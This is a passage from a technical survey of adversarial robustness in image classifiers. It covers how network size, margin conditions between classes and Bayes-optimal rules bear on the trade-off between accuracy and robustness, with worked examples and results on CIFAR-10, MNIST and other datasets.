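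Khromov and Singh tested this by giving random labels to between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images and training convolutional networks of many widths at each noise level. At every level, sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased. More noise moved the peak towards wider networks, as it does the interpolation threshold. The widest networks fitted even completely random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

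At a fixed width, sensitivity also rose and then fell as the label noise increased. While a network can still fit the wrong labels, each additional one makes it more sensitive. Once there are too many to fit, the network moves towards giving similar outputs for every input. In the limit, it gives the same output for every input and classifies no better than chance. Low sensitivity is therefore useful only in a classifier that also separates the classes.

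Sensitivity also peaked on CIFAR-100 with its original labels, so label noise is not necessary for the peak. Noise does, however, affect how far results carry over to other settings. Sensitivity may drop sharply beyond the threshold partly because noisy labels made the networks near it steeper. With clean labels, increasing width may reduce sensitivity less.

### Whether a sensitivity peak explains robustness

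If sensitivity rises up to the threshold and falls beyond it, size could reduce robustness in experiments with small networks and increase it in experiments with large ones. Such a peak could explain the ImageNet result of Kurakin and colleagues.

Gupta and colleagues report no such reversal, even though their networks ranged from too small to fit the data to larger than necessary. Their result is compatible with a peak in sensitivity. Below the threshold, a wider network may separate the classes better, so its score gap can grow faster than its Lipschitz constant, L. Suppose the gap rises from 1 to 4 while L rises from 10 to 20. The guaranteed distance then increases from 0.1 to 0.2. If L falls to 16 beyond the threshold and the gap stays at 4, the distance rises to 0.25, so robustness improves throughout even though sensitivity rises and then falls.

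The guaranteed distance may also gain nothing beyond the threshold, if the score gap shrinks as fast as L. Gamba and colleagues and Khromov and Singh compared their slopes with test error on unmodified inputs, not with accuracy under attack. Khromov and Singh did create adversarial versions of training images, but only to measure the slope at more points, which raised their lower bound slightly. The peak and fall make a benefit from extra width plausible, but showing that the fall causes such a benefit would require measuring score gaps, slopes and robust accuracy in the same networks, on both sides of the threshold.

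### Average sensitivity and worst-case attacks

Earlier work had connected low sensitivity with good performance on new data. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) compared thousands of fully connected networks, nearly all of which fitted their training data exactly. Networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm on test images had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Training on random labels raised the norm, while data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, lowered it. According to *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020), sensitivity to random perturbations predicts test loss in convolutional networks as well.

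Novak and colleagues distinguish their measurements from research on adversarial examples, because they studied average sensitivity and ordinary test performance. An attacker looks for the most damaging direction rather than choosing one at random. If a score changes linearly with the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the worst perturbation of a given L2 length changes it about 55 times as much as a typical random one (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072). A network can therefore withstand a large amount of random noise and still fail under a much smaller attack.

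A Jacobian norm avoids most of this problem because it includes the steepest direction. With ten classes, the norm that Novak and colleagues used is at most about 3.2 times the slope in that direction. However, they measured changes in the predicted probabilities, which hardly move when a network is very confident. Large scores can therefore make this measure tiny without making the network more robust, just as they can cause gradient masking. In their results, some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images.

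A slope measurement also describes a function only immediately around the point where it was taken. The function can be flat at an image but change sharply a short distance away, within the attack radius. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the slope at 1 would not reveal the narrow strip of wrong answers between 1.05 and 1.10.

Averaging the slope over images can also hide differences in robustness. Suppose two networks give every image a score gap of 3, the gap changes at a constant rate around each image, and the average slope is 2 in both networks. In the first network, the slope is 2 at every image, so every boundary is 1.5 units away. In the second, the slope is 0.5 at half the images and 3.5 at the other half, so the boundaries are 6 and about 0.86 units away. An attack with a radius of 1 fails on every image in the first network and succeeds on half of them in the second. The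 maximum slope can also mislead, because it depends on the single image with the steepest slope, which has almost no effect on robust accuracy.

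## Why a closer fit could bring robustness when the classes have a margin

Suggala and colleagues gave a theoretical explanation for why larger networks are more robust after standard training. If the best possible classifier for a data distribution is robust, and larger networks come closer to it, then larger networks should become more robust even when they are trained only for accuracy. The explanation requires the classes to be far enough apart. It also contains an unproved step, because classifiers that are equally accurate on the data can differ greatly in how well they withstand attacks.

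### A definition with a reference classifier

A Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the more probable label at every point where data occur. No classifier has a lower standard risk, but its risk can still be above zero. If 30% of the labels in some region are wrong, it disagrees with 30% of the labels there.

Many researchers hold that accuracy and robustness conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, includes an informal theorem that, for some distributions, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weakly informative features, but a robust classifier has to ignore those features and accept lower accuracy. Suggala and colleagues argue that the usual definition of adversarial risk creates much of the apparent conflict. Suppose inputs are single numbers, positive numbers belong to class A, negative numbers to class B, and the attack radius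 is 0.1. Moving the input 0.05 to −0.02 changes a perfect classifier's answer from A to B. The usual definition counts this as a successful attack, although B is the correct answer for the new input.

Their revised definition excludes such perturbations. With g as the reference classifier (for photographs, a human viewer), it is

R_adv(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with g(x + δ) = g(x) of { ℓ(f(x + δ), g(x)) − ℓ(f(x), g(x)) } ]

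R_adv(f) differs from the excess adversarial risk G(f) because it restricts the perturbations and compares f with g(x) instead of the recorded label y. With the 0/1 loss, R_adv(f) is the share of points where f agrees with g at first but an allowed perturbation makes it disagree.

By Theorem 1 in the paper, if g is Bayes-optimal, then every classifier that minimises R(f) + λ·R_adv(f) is also Bayes-optimal, for any λ ≥ 0. In the proof for the 0/1 loss, a classifier that copies g everywhere has the lowest possible standard risk, and its adversarial risk is zero because no allowed perturbation changes g's label. A classifier that is not Bayes-optimal has a higher standard risk, and its adversarial risk cannot be negative, so its total is higher.

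There is no trade-off largely because g is chosen so that the same classifier is the standard for both accuracy and robustness. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off returns if g is not Bayes-optimal. Increasing λ then shifts the preference from classifiers close to the Bayes-optimal one towards classifiers close to g. People label photographs well, but they may not be Bayes-optimal for a particular dataset. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) proposes a training loss based on a similar idea, with the Bayes classifier as its optimum, and treats vulnerability close to the class border as reasonable.

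### The margin condition

Theorem 1 does not cover the usual definition. Theorems 2 and 3 extend the result to it under a margin condition: some Bayes-optimal rule η must keep its prediction within the attack radius of almost every data point. Formally,

Pr( there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and η(x′) ≠ η(x) ) = 0

Theorem 2 removes the restriction on perturbations but still uses g for the correct answers. Theorem 3 uses the recorded labels instead, which gives the usual excess risk G(f). If the margin condition holds, every minimiser of R(f) + λ·G(f) is Bayes-optimal, including at λ = 1, the usual setting for adversarial training. The proof for the 0/1 loss follows the same pattern as before. The rule η has the lowest possible standard risk, and no perturbation within the radius changes its predictions, so G(η) = 0.

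The condition requires an empty region between the classes. Data points that η assigns to different classes must be more than 2ε apart, because a boundary between two points is at most half their distance from one of them. Label noise does not break the condition, because η assigns each point its more probable label, even when the label in the data is wrong.

The theorems allow the classifier to be any measurable function, a far larger set than any one network can represent. For the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))), they also require the probability of the label +1 to differ from one half by more than some constant γ > 0 at almost every data point.

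The proof uses this second assumption because the logistic loss has a best score at each point as well as a best label. If +1 has probability p, the best score is log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.85 for p = 0.7 and approaches zero as p approaches one half. The assumption keeps the best scores at least ξ = log((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) away from zero. If some of a classifier's scores fall short of ξ in the direction of the more probable label, moving them towards ξ lowers the standard risk without raising the adversarial part, so the classifier cannot be a minimiser.

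Suggala and colleagues call the assumption mild because γ can be tiny. It excludes data on which the label probability passes smoothly through one half, but if the classes have a margin, the probability can cross one half in the empty region between them. A later paper, *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), uses a different argument to obtain guarantees for smooth losses. It proves that minimising a suitable smooth loss under attack also minimises the error rate under attack whenever the lowest possible error rate is zero, which requires separated classes and noise-free labels.

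### What happens without a margin

According to Theorem 4, the margin condition is necessary. If no Bayes-optimal rule satisfies it, the minimisers of R(f) + λ·G(f) stop being Bayes-optimal once λ is large enough.

To prove this, Suggala and colleagues consider the share of data points that violate the condition under each Bayes-optimal rule, and let p be the greatest lower bound of these shares. At a violating point, the rule's prediction is correct with probability at least one half, and an attack can then make it wrong. Every Bayes-optimal rule therefore has an excess risk of at least p/2 and a joint risk of at least λp/2. A constant classifier, which gives the same answer for every input, has no excess risk and a standard risk of at most 1, so if λ > 2/p, its joint risk is lower than that of every Bayes-optimal rule. The argument requires p to be above zero, which the proof assumes. In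 principle, p could be zero even if every rule had a positive share, because the shares could come arbitrarily close to zero.

A dataset from the same paper illustrates that the bound 2/p can be far larger than necessary. The inputs are spread evenly over two squares with sides of length 2, centred at −2 and +2 on the first axis. Each label is +1 with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and −1 with probability 0.7 in the left-hand square. The lowest possible standard risk is therefore 0.30. Under the L-infinity norm, a vertical cut at 0 satisfies the margin condition up to ε = 1.

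At ε = 1.5, every Bayes-optimal rule leaves at least a quarter of the points open to attack, so p = 0.25 and 2/p = 8. The rule was correct on 70% of those points before the attack, so the excess risk is at least 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. The best Bayes-optimal rule has a joint risk of 0.30 + 0.175λ, compared with 0.50 for a constant answer. The constant answer is better once λ exceeds about 1.14, but at λ = 1 the Bayes-optimal rule is still better.

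Suggala and colleagues tested the theory by drawing 100,000 training examples from the squares and fitting linear classifiers. Standard risk stayed at 0.30 for radii up to 1 and could rise at larger radii. With a small λ, the risk stayed at 0.30 even beyond the margin, as the calculation predicts.

A few points near the boundary need not cause a large loss of standard accuracy. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, replace the yes-or-no condition with a margin rate τ, the share of data within a distance r of the Bayes boundary. An attack of radius r adds at most τ to the error of the Bayes-optimal rule. The classifier with the lowest error under attack does at least as well under attack as that rule, and its standard error is no higher than its error under attack, so its standard error is at most τ above the optimum. In the two squares, 5% of the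 points lie within 1.1 of a cut at 0, so the most robust classifier at that radius has a standard error of at most 0.35.

The radius still matters. Chowdhury and Urner also construct a distribution with separated classes and noise-free labels where a radius slightly above their bound can make the most accurate classifier and the most robust classifier disagree on half the data.

If data occur everywhere on both sides of the Bayes boundary, the margin condition fails at every radius. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) studied this case for two classes and unrestricted classifiers in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*. They found that if the gap between the two labels' probabilities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary, adversarial training at λ = 1 moves the boundary by at most order √ε, or order ε if the Bayes boundary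 is smooth. A small shift reduces accuracy only a little because the two labels are almost equally likely near the boundary.

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that when labels are noise-free, under fairly general conditions, the boundary of the most robust classifier stays within ε of the Bayes boundary. It also finds that equally robust classifiers can have different standard risks, so some of the apparent trade-off depends on which one training produces. Without a margin, then, robustness can reduce accuracy, but the reduction can be small when the attack radius is small.

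### From greater capacity to lower risk

Suggala and colleagues use Theorem 3 to explain the effect of network size. Let F be the set of functions that a network of a given size can represent, and let R* be the lowest possible standard risk. Call the minimiser of the standard objective within F f_std, and the minimiser of the joint objective f_adv. Their argument has four steps:

1. As F becomes richer, the standard risk of f_std falls towards R*, so f_std approaches a Bayes-optimal rule.
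2. If the margin condition holds, the minimiser of the joint objective over all functions is Bayes-optimal too.
3. With enough capacity, standard and adversarial training should therefore lead to similar classifiers.
4. As networks grow, f_std should have a lower joint risk and f_adv should have a lower standard risk.

The prediction for f_std would explain why larger networks resist attacks better after standard training, and the prediction for f_adv would explain why they are also more accurate on unmodified inputs after adversarial training. Suggala and colleagues' experiments with small radii agreed with both predictions.

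The prediction for f_adv follows from a simple inequality. Excess risk cannot be negative, because δ = 0 is always an allowed perturbation. Therefore

R* ≤ R(f_adv) ≤ R(f_adv) + λ·G(f_adv)

If F becomes rich enough to approximate a rule that is both accurate and robust, the right-hand side falls to R*. The standard risk of f_adv lies between R* and the right-hand side, so it falls to R* as well.

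No such inequality supports the prediction for f_std, because a low standard risk places no upper limit on G(f_std). Theorem 3 shows that every minimiser of the joint objective is Bayes-optimal, but the prediction would need the converse, that every Bayes-optimal rule also minimises the joint objective.

### Many rules with the same accuracy

The two squares show that the converse is false. No data occur between −1 and +1 on the first axis, so a vertical cut anywhere in that range is Bayes-optimal. The cuts differ under an L-infinity attack with a radius of 1:

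| Position of the cut | Standard error | Points an attack can flip | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 12.5% | 0.388 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 24.8% | 0.473 |

With the cut at 0.99, an attack can push any point in the right-hand square across the boundary if its first coordinate is below 1.99. These points make up 49.5% of that square and about 24.8% of all the data. The classifier was correct on 70% of them before the attack, so the error rises by about 0.173.

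For a cut at t between 0 and 1, the excess risk is 0.175t. Adversarial training therefore favours t = 0 for any λ above zero. Standard risk is the same for every t, so the standard objective does not favour any cut.

The margin condition causes this ambiguity. Suggala and colleagues note that if there were only one Bayes-optimal rule, perfect standard training would be enough for robustness under their revised definition. Under the usual definition, robustness without loss of accuracy requires an empty region between the classes, and Bayes-optimal rules can label that region differently. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning* describes the worst case, a classifier that agrees with the Bayes rule wherever data occur and predicts the opposite label everywhere else.

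More data may not help, because none of it falls in the empty region. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2020) gives an example with a histogram classifier, which divides the input space into cells and takes a majority vote in each. One class occupies the interval from 0 to 0.25, and the other the interval from 0.5 to 1. With enough examples, the classifier creates an empty cell from 0.25 to 0.5 and assigns it to the second class by default. The boundary then sits at the edge of the first class. Accuracy on unmodified inputs is perfect, but accuracy under attacks of radius 0.1 stays at 80% however many examples the classifier receives.

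A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, would place the boundary close to 0.375 and withstand the same attacks. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers approach the best possible robust accuracy as the training set grows, if the classes are more than twice the attack radius apart. The same holds for kernel classifiers, which give nearby examples more weight, if the weight falls fast enough with distance.

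Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's later paper, *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021), defines a natural target for such methods. The target classifier follows the Bayes-optimal rule where data occur and gives every other point the label of the nearest data region. No other rule with the same accuracy can have a larger safe region around every data point. In the two-squares example, the target is the cut at 0. For larger networks to become more robust in the way Suggala and colleagues propose, training would have to label empty regions roughly as this target does.

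### Nearly optimal but fragile rules

Networks only approximate a Bayes-optimal rule, and small departures from it can cause large losses under attack. In the two squares, disagreeing with the Bayes-optimal rule at a point raises the expected error there from 0.3 to 0.7. A classifier whose standard risk is within 0.001 of the optimum can therefore disagree with the rule on at most 0.25% of the data.

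Those disagreements can still be close to every point. Suppose a classifier uses the cut at 0 but gives the wrong answer in thin vertical strips, each 0.001 wide and spaced 0.5 apart. The strips cover 0.2% of the data and raise the standard risk from 0.30 to 0.3008. Every data point lies within 0.25 of a strip, so an attack with that radius can produce either answer at any point, and the error under attack is 100%.

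Theorem 6 describes the same problem for linear classifiers. Each input has d features, and the two classes have opposite means, w* and −w*, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every feature. Only k features have non-zero means, so the optimal classifier ignores the others. Another classifier could have the optimal weights on the k useful features but a weight of 1/√(d − k), positive or negative, on each of the rest.

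On ordinary inputs, noise in the irrelevant features mostly cancels out. In the case used in the proof, where ‖w*‖² is about 4.83, the error on these inputs is 2.3%, compared with an optimum of 1.4%. But an attacker can choose the direction of each change so that the effects add up. With 10,000 irrelevant features, changing each by 0.097 shifts the score by 9.7, twice the score's average size, and flips the predictions for more than 95% of the points. The optimal classifier ignores the changed features, so these attacks count even under the revised definition.

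Theorem 5 concerns a model class too small to contain the optimal classifier. All d features are equally informative, but the restricted classifier can use only half of them. Its standard error is 0.16, compared with 0.08 for the optimal classifier. By changing each feature by an amount of order 1/√d, an attacker can push the used features towards the wrong class and the unused ones the other way. This changes the restricted classifier's answer but leaves the optimal classifier's score unchanged.

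The theorem puts the resulting adversarial risk above 0.95, but under the definition it can be at most 0.92. A point counts only if the two classifiers agree on it before the attack, and because their error rates differ by 0.08, they must disagree on at least 8% of the points. A large enough perturbation of this kind still flips most points. Fragility in a restricted class does not contradict the capacity argument, but the nearly optimal classifier in Theorem 6 does, because its standard risk is very close to that of a robust classifier.

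Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, tested whether neural networks find the robust rule when one exists. They fitted statistical models to photographs of faces and handwritten digits, then generated new images from those models so that they could calculate the Bayes-optimal classifier, which is impossible for ordinary photographs. They built 15 two-class datasets on which that classifier was robust and trained a convolutional network on each. They also trained support vector machines, which look for a boundary far from the training examples.

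The networks were accurate but fragile on all 15 datasets. In smile recognition, attacks needed an average L2 perturbation of 3.14 to fool the Bayes-optimal classifier but only 0.86 to fool the network. They needed 0.58 to fool a support vector machine limited to a flat boundary, and 2.23 to fool one that could learn a curved boundary by comparing distances between images. A more robust rule than the network's was therefore learnable from the same data.

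Richardson and Weiss increased the first layer from 4 to 32 filters, varied the depth from about 10 to 20 layers, and used up to a million training images, but robustness did not improve significantly. They tested modest networks on synthetic two-class problems, so larger networks might still be more robust. But the result is direct evidence that an accurate network can lack robustness even when the Bayes-optimal rule is robust.

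### Weights that standard training never changes

Theorem 7 shows how gradient descent can learn a fragile classifier even with unlimited data. It uses a linear classifier with d features, of which k are useful and the other d − k are zero in every example. Classifiers that differ only in their weights on the zero features have the same standard risk.

The gradient of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the value of the corresponding feature, so it is zero for the unused features. Gradient descent therefore leaves the weights on those features at their random initial values. An attacker can make the features non-zero and exploit these weights.

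Suppose there are 10,000 unused features with random weights of typical size 0.01. The absolute values of the weights add up to about 80, so changing each feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score reduces the score by about 8. If the average score is 4.83, as in the previous example, this changes most predictions. Adding unused features therefore makes the classifier easier to fool at a fixed radius, whereas greater size was expected to make it harder to fool.

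Adversarial training penalizes the unused weights, which the standard loss does not. By Theorem 9, for a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the adversarial training objective is at most the standard risk plus λε times a norm of the weights. For L-infinity attacks, that norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so shrinking the unused weights lowers the bound. Weight decay would also shrink them. Theorem 7 therefore applies to plain gradient descent starting from weights that are not negligible, and does not cover common training procedures such as the one Gupta and colleagues used. In other solvable models, gradient descent selects different solutions.

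### Finite data and exact fitting

The capacity argument concerns the true risk, but training minimises the training loss. Suggala and colleagues caution that their explanation is accurate only when the true risk and the training loss behave similarly.

Approaching the Bayes-optimal rule can help robustness, but fitting noisy training labels more closely can destroy it. In the two squares, a Bayes-optimal classifier disagrees with about 30% of the training labels, while a model beyond the interpolation threshold can fit all of them. With 100,000 training examples, a typical point has about 500 others within an L-infinity distance of 0.1, and about 150 of these have the less common label. A classifier that fits every example must give both answers within that distance of nearly every point, so its error under attack is close to 100% whatever its size. Images have thousands of dimensions, though,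 and training images with different labels may seldom be this close together.

Averaging over more examples can reduce the effect of noise, but robustness needs more averaging than accuracy does. A nearest-neighbour classifier can take a majority vote among the k closest examples instead of copying the label of the closest one. To reach the best possible accuracy, k must grow with the number of examples n, but it can grow very slowly. In a one-dimensional example where the probability of a positive label equals the input x, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that k must grow faster than log n for the classifier to approach their robust target. An attacker needs to find only one wrong prediction near a point, so the vote must be reliable throughout that point's neighbourhood.

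The amount of data needed can also grow rapidly with the input dimension. Morris and colleagues extend their result on boundaries to finite samples, but the extension requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, where ε is the radius, d is the input dimension and C is a constant between 1.5 and 3. With ten input dimensions, a radius of 0.1 and C = 2, this is about 10²⁰ examples, before constant factors. Photographs have far more than ten dimensions, so the guarantee is of no practical use for them.

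### Additional features and the attack radius

Even without finite data or unused weights, a richer class improves robustness only up to a certain radius in the Gaussian model behind Theorem 5. Each of the d features has a mean of √(2/d) towards the correct class and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Consider a classifier that adds up m of them with equal weights. An L-infinity attack can move every feature by ε towards the wrong class, so its mean falls to √(2/d) − ε. The sum of m features then has a mean of m·(√(2/d) − ε) and a standard deviation of √m. The paper's formula for Gaussian data gives

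error under attack = Φ( √m · (ε − √(2/d)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If ε is smaller than √(2/d), each feature still points towards the correct class on average after the attack, and using more features lowers the error. If ε is larger, each feature points the wrong way on average, and using more features makes the wrong answer more likely.

Writing the radius as ε = c/√d makes the comparison between all the features and half of them independent of d:

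| c | All features | Half the features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

At c = 0.5, the attack adds about ten percentage points of error to either classifier, so the advantage of using all the features comes entirely from better accuracy on unmodified inputs. Borji tried to test this alternative explanation in neural networks. At c = 2, the classifier with half the features does better than the full one, but always giving the same answer does better than both, with an error of 0.50.

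The radius at which the curves cross, √(2/d), shrinks as the same total information is spread over more features. It is 0.1 with 200 features and 0.01 with 20,000. The weak features improve accuracy on ordinary inputs. They also improve it under attack if the attack's radius is below the crossing point, but they reduce it at larger radii, where they match *From Approximation to Emergence*'s description of features that are useful on ordinary inputs but harmful under attack.

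## Whether real datasets have the required margin

Suggala and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when the classes have a margin, meaning that examples of different classes are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the attack radius. They left open whether common image datasets have this margin at the usual radii. On CIFAR-10, where the usual L-infinity radius is 8/255, any two images from different classes would have to differ by more than 16/255, or about 0.063, in at least one pixel value.

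The margin condition applies to every image that the data distribution could produce, but researchers have only a sample. Some have asked people whether a perturbation changes what an image shows, and others have measured the distances between images in their sample.

### Perturbations that change what people see

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Separate groups labelled unmodified images, images with an ordinary attack, and images whose perturbations were meant to mislead people as well as a network. In the CIFAR-10 studies, they steered the attack with a measure of visual similarity, to keep one version of the image close to the original and make the other look different. For MNIST, a team member edited digits by hand. The L0 norm in the table counts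 changed pixels.

| Norm and data | Size of the change | Accuracy on unmodified images | Ordinary attack | Attack meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Suggala and colleagues took the last row as a sign that CIFAR-10 fails the margin condition at a radius of 0.1, and expected adversarial training at that radius to lower clean accuracy. Their inference assumes that people's labels are Bayes-optimal even on perturbed images. But if a perturbed photograph never occurs in the data, a Bayes-optimal rule can give it any label, including the original one. Participants may also have given some wrong answers because a picture had become hard to recognise, not because it now showed something else. Their average confidence fell from 4.45 to 3.04 on a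 five-point scale, which is consistent with this explanation.

The study therefore shows that people are not robust at these radii, but a classifier could still be. The radii were also large, with the L-infinity radius more than three times 8/255 and the L2 radius twelve times the one Croce and Hein used. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller perturbations might not fool people.

### Distances between the classes

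Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distances directly. For every training image, they searched for the closest training image with a different label, and they repeated the search from each test image to the training set. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine classes. The smallest L-infinity distances were:

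| Dataset | Attack radius ε | Required distance 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets have the required margin, and SVHN exceeds it by the smallest factor. MNIST's margin would also be large enough at the radius of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used, which requires a distance of 0.6. CIFAR-10's margin is just large enough even at 0.1, the radius at which people mislabelled most of the misleading images.

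Two of the datasets had the required margin only after Yang and colleagues excluded a few images. SVHN contained one image twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and another 5 was very close to an image wrongly labelled as a 1. The team removed three of the 73,257 training examples. In Restricted ImageNet, they ignored three pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels, such as cat and dog, and two very noisy images. With the duplicates included, the smallest distance between images with different labels would be zero in both datasets.

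Removing wrong labels is reasonable, since label noise doesn't break the margin condition. It is harder to justify when a picture is ambiguous, because its two conflicting labels may reflect a real overlap between the classes. There are so few cases that the effect on average accuracy would be tiny either way.

### Why a sample can overstate the separation

Adding images to a sample can only shrink its smallest distance or leave it unchanged, so that distance is an upper estimate of the smallest distance in the population. The table is consistent with this. In every dataset, the comparison of test with training images involves fewer pairs than the comparison within the training set, and its smallest distance is larger.

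None of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs was within 0.062 of a training photograph from another class. If the test set is representative, fewer than about 0.03% of new photographs would be that close, at 95% confidence. Yang and colleagues argue that close pairs are rare enough for a classifier to be accurate and robust on these test sets, even if the classes come close together in the population. But the 0.03% bound limits only how often a new photograph falls near one of the 50,000 training photographs from another class, so the classes could still meet where the sample has no close pairs.

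In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers assigned labels at random, and the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10. They took this as evidence that images of the same class lie closer together than images of different classes. But both randomly labelled datasets pass the 2ε test, and no classifier could predict random labels on new images better than chance. Passing the test on a sample therefore doesn't show that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the population.

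The test is easy to pass in the L-infinity norm because the norm measures only the largest difference between two images' values. Two photographs with 3,072 values each will usually differ a lot in at least one value, whatever they show. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from a training image to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the real labels and 0.476 with random labels.

### A robust classifier built from distances

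If the separation does hold in the population, it guarantees a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Let the classes be at least 2r apart. Yang and colleagues give each class i the score

f(x)ᵢ = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and predict the class with the lowest score. Moving an input by some amount changes its distance to any class by at most that amount, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.

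For CIFAR-10, r is half the minimum class separation of 0.212, or 0.106. A photograph of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 0.212 from every other class. After a perturbation of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the cat class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the prediction stays the same. The same is true of any perturbation smaller than r.

The construction uses the distance to every image that could belong to a class, and nobody knows the full set of such images. If it uses only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, and the guarantee no longer covers new images. For example, a test photograph may be 0.22 from the nearest training image of another class but even farther from the nearest one of its own, in which case the classifier mislabels it.

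Yang and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks can represent such a classifier by training them adversarially on data that included the test images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 100% on unmodified images and 99.99% under attack, and the results on MNIST and SVHN were almost as high. The architectures are therefore flexible enough to be accurate and robust on these images, but the experiment does not show whether training can find such a function without using the test set.

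### What trained networks did

Without the test images, the results were much worse. A wide ResNet with standard training classified 93.8% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, but 0.0% under a ten-step PGD attack with a radius of 0.031. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 43.5% and lowered clean accuracy to 83.5%. The adversarially trained network was 93.5% accurate under attack on its training photographs, so its robustness mostly did not extend to new ones.

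Yang and colleagues also searched around each test image for the steepest change in the network's outputs. This averaged 426 after standard training and 26 after adversarial training. Adding dropout often narrowed the gap between training and test results but did not always improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training with dropout reached 43.1% accuracy under attack. Dropout improved a related method, which penalises changes in the outputs, from 48.6% to 52.3%.

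*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise locates the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and emphasises the amount of training data.

The MNIST results include a comparison of two network sizes after standard training. The smaller network had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and the larger had four convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. Both fitted the training data exactly, and neither used weight decay.

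| Standard training on MNIST | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Ten-step PGD, radius 0.1 | 59.8% | 86.0% |
| Stronger attack aimed at each wrong class | 47.3% | 81.4% |
| Average steepest change in outputs | 67 | 23 |

Higher clean accuracy can't explain a gain this large, and the larger network was also smoother. Training without weight decay removes one of the doubts about Gupta and colleagues' experiments. But the comparison uses single training runs of two different architectures, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of depth or design.

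On CIFAR-10, the network with standard training was vulnerable to adversarial examples despite the measured separation, even though it was about as wide as the larger network that Mądry and colleagues tested.

### A distribution where accuracy costs robustness

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can lie in the data, so that neither more examples nor better training would remove it. In their distribution, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

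With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 towards the correct class and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore use the average.

An L-infinity attack with a radius of 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. The average then points to the correct class only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

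No classifier can avoid the conflict. The strong feature points to the wrong class in 5% of the examples. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies 1% of all examples, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%. When the two kinds of feature disagree, its prediction therefore matches the weak features at least 80% of the time.

The attacker can now take the 95% of examples with a correct strong feature and reverse their weak features. The results have exactly the same distribution as unmodified examples of the opposite class with a wrong strong feature. The classifier again sides with the weak features at least 80% of the time, and this time they are misleading. It is right on at most 20% of these examples, which make up 95% of the data, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. In general, clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ limits accuracy under attack to

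δ · p / (1 − p)

Tsipras and colleagues also prove that if η is at least 4/√d, a linear classifier trained with a standard loss on the full distribution has more than 99% accuracy on clean inputs and less than 1% under attack. Because this result holds for the full distribution, unlimited data would not make the classifier robust. Adversarial training gives an accuracy of p both on clean inputs and under attack.

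### Why the margin theorem still holds

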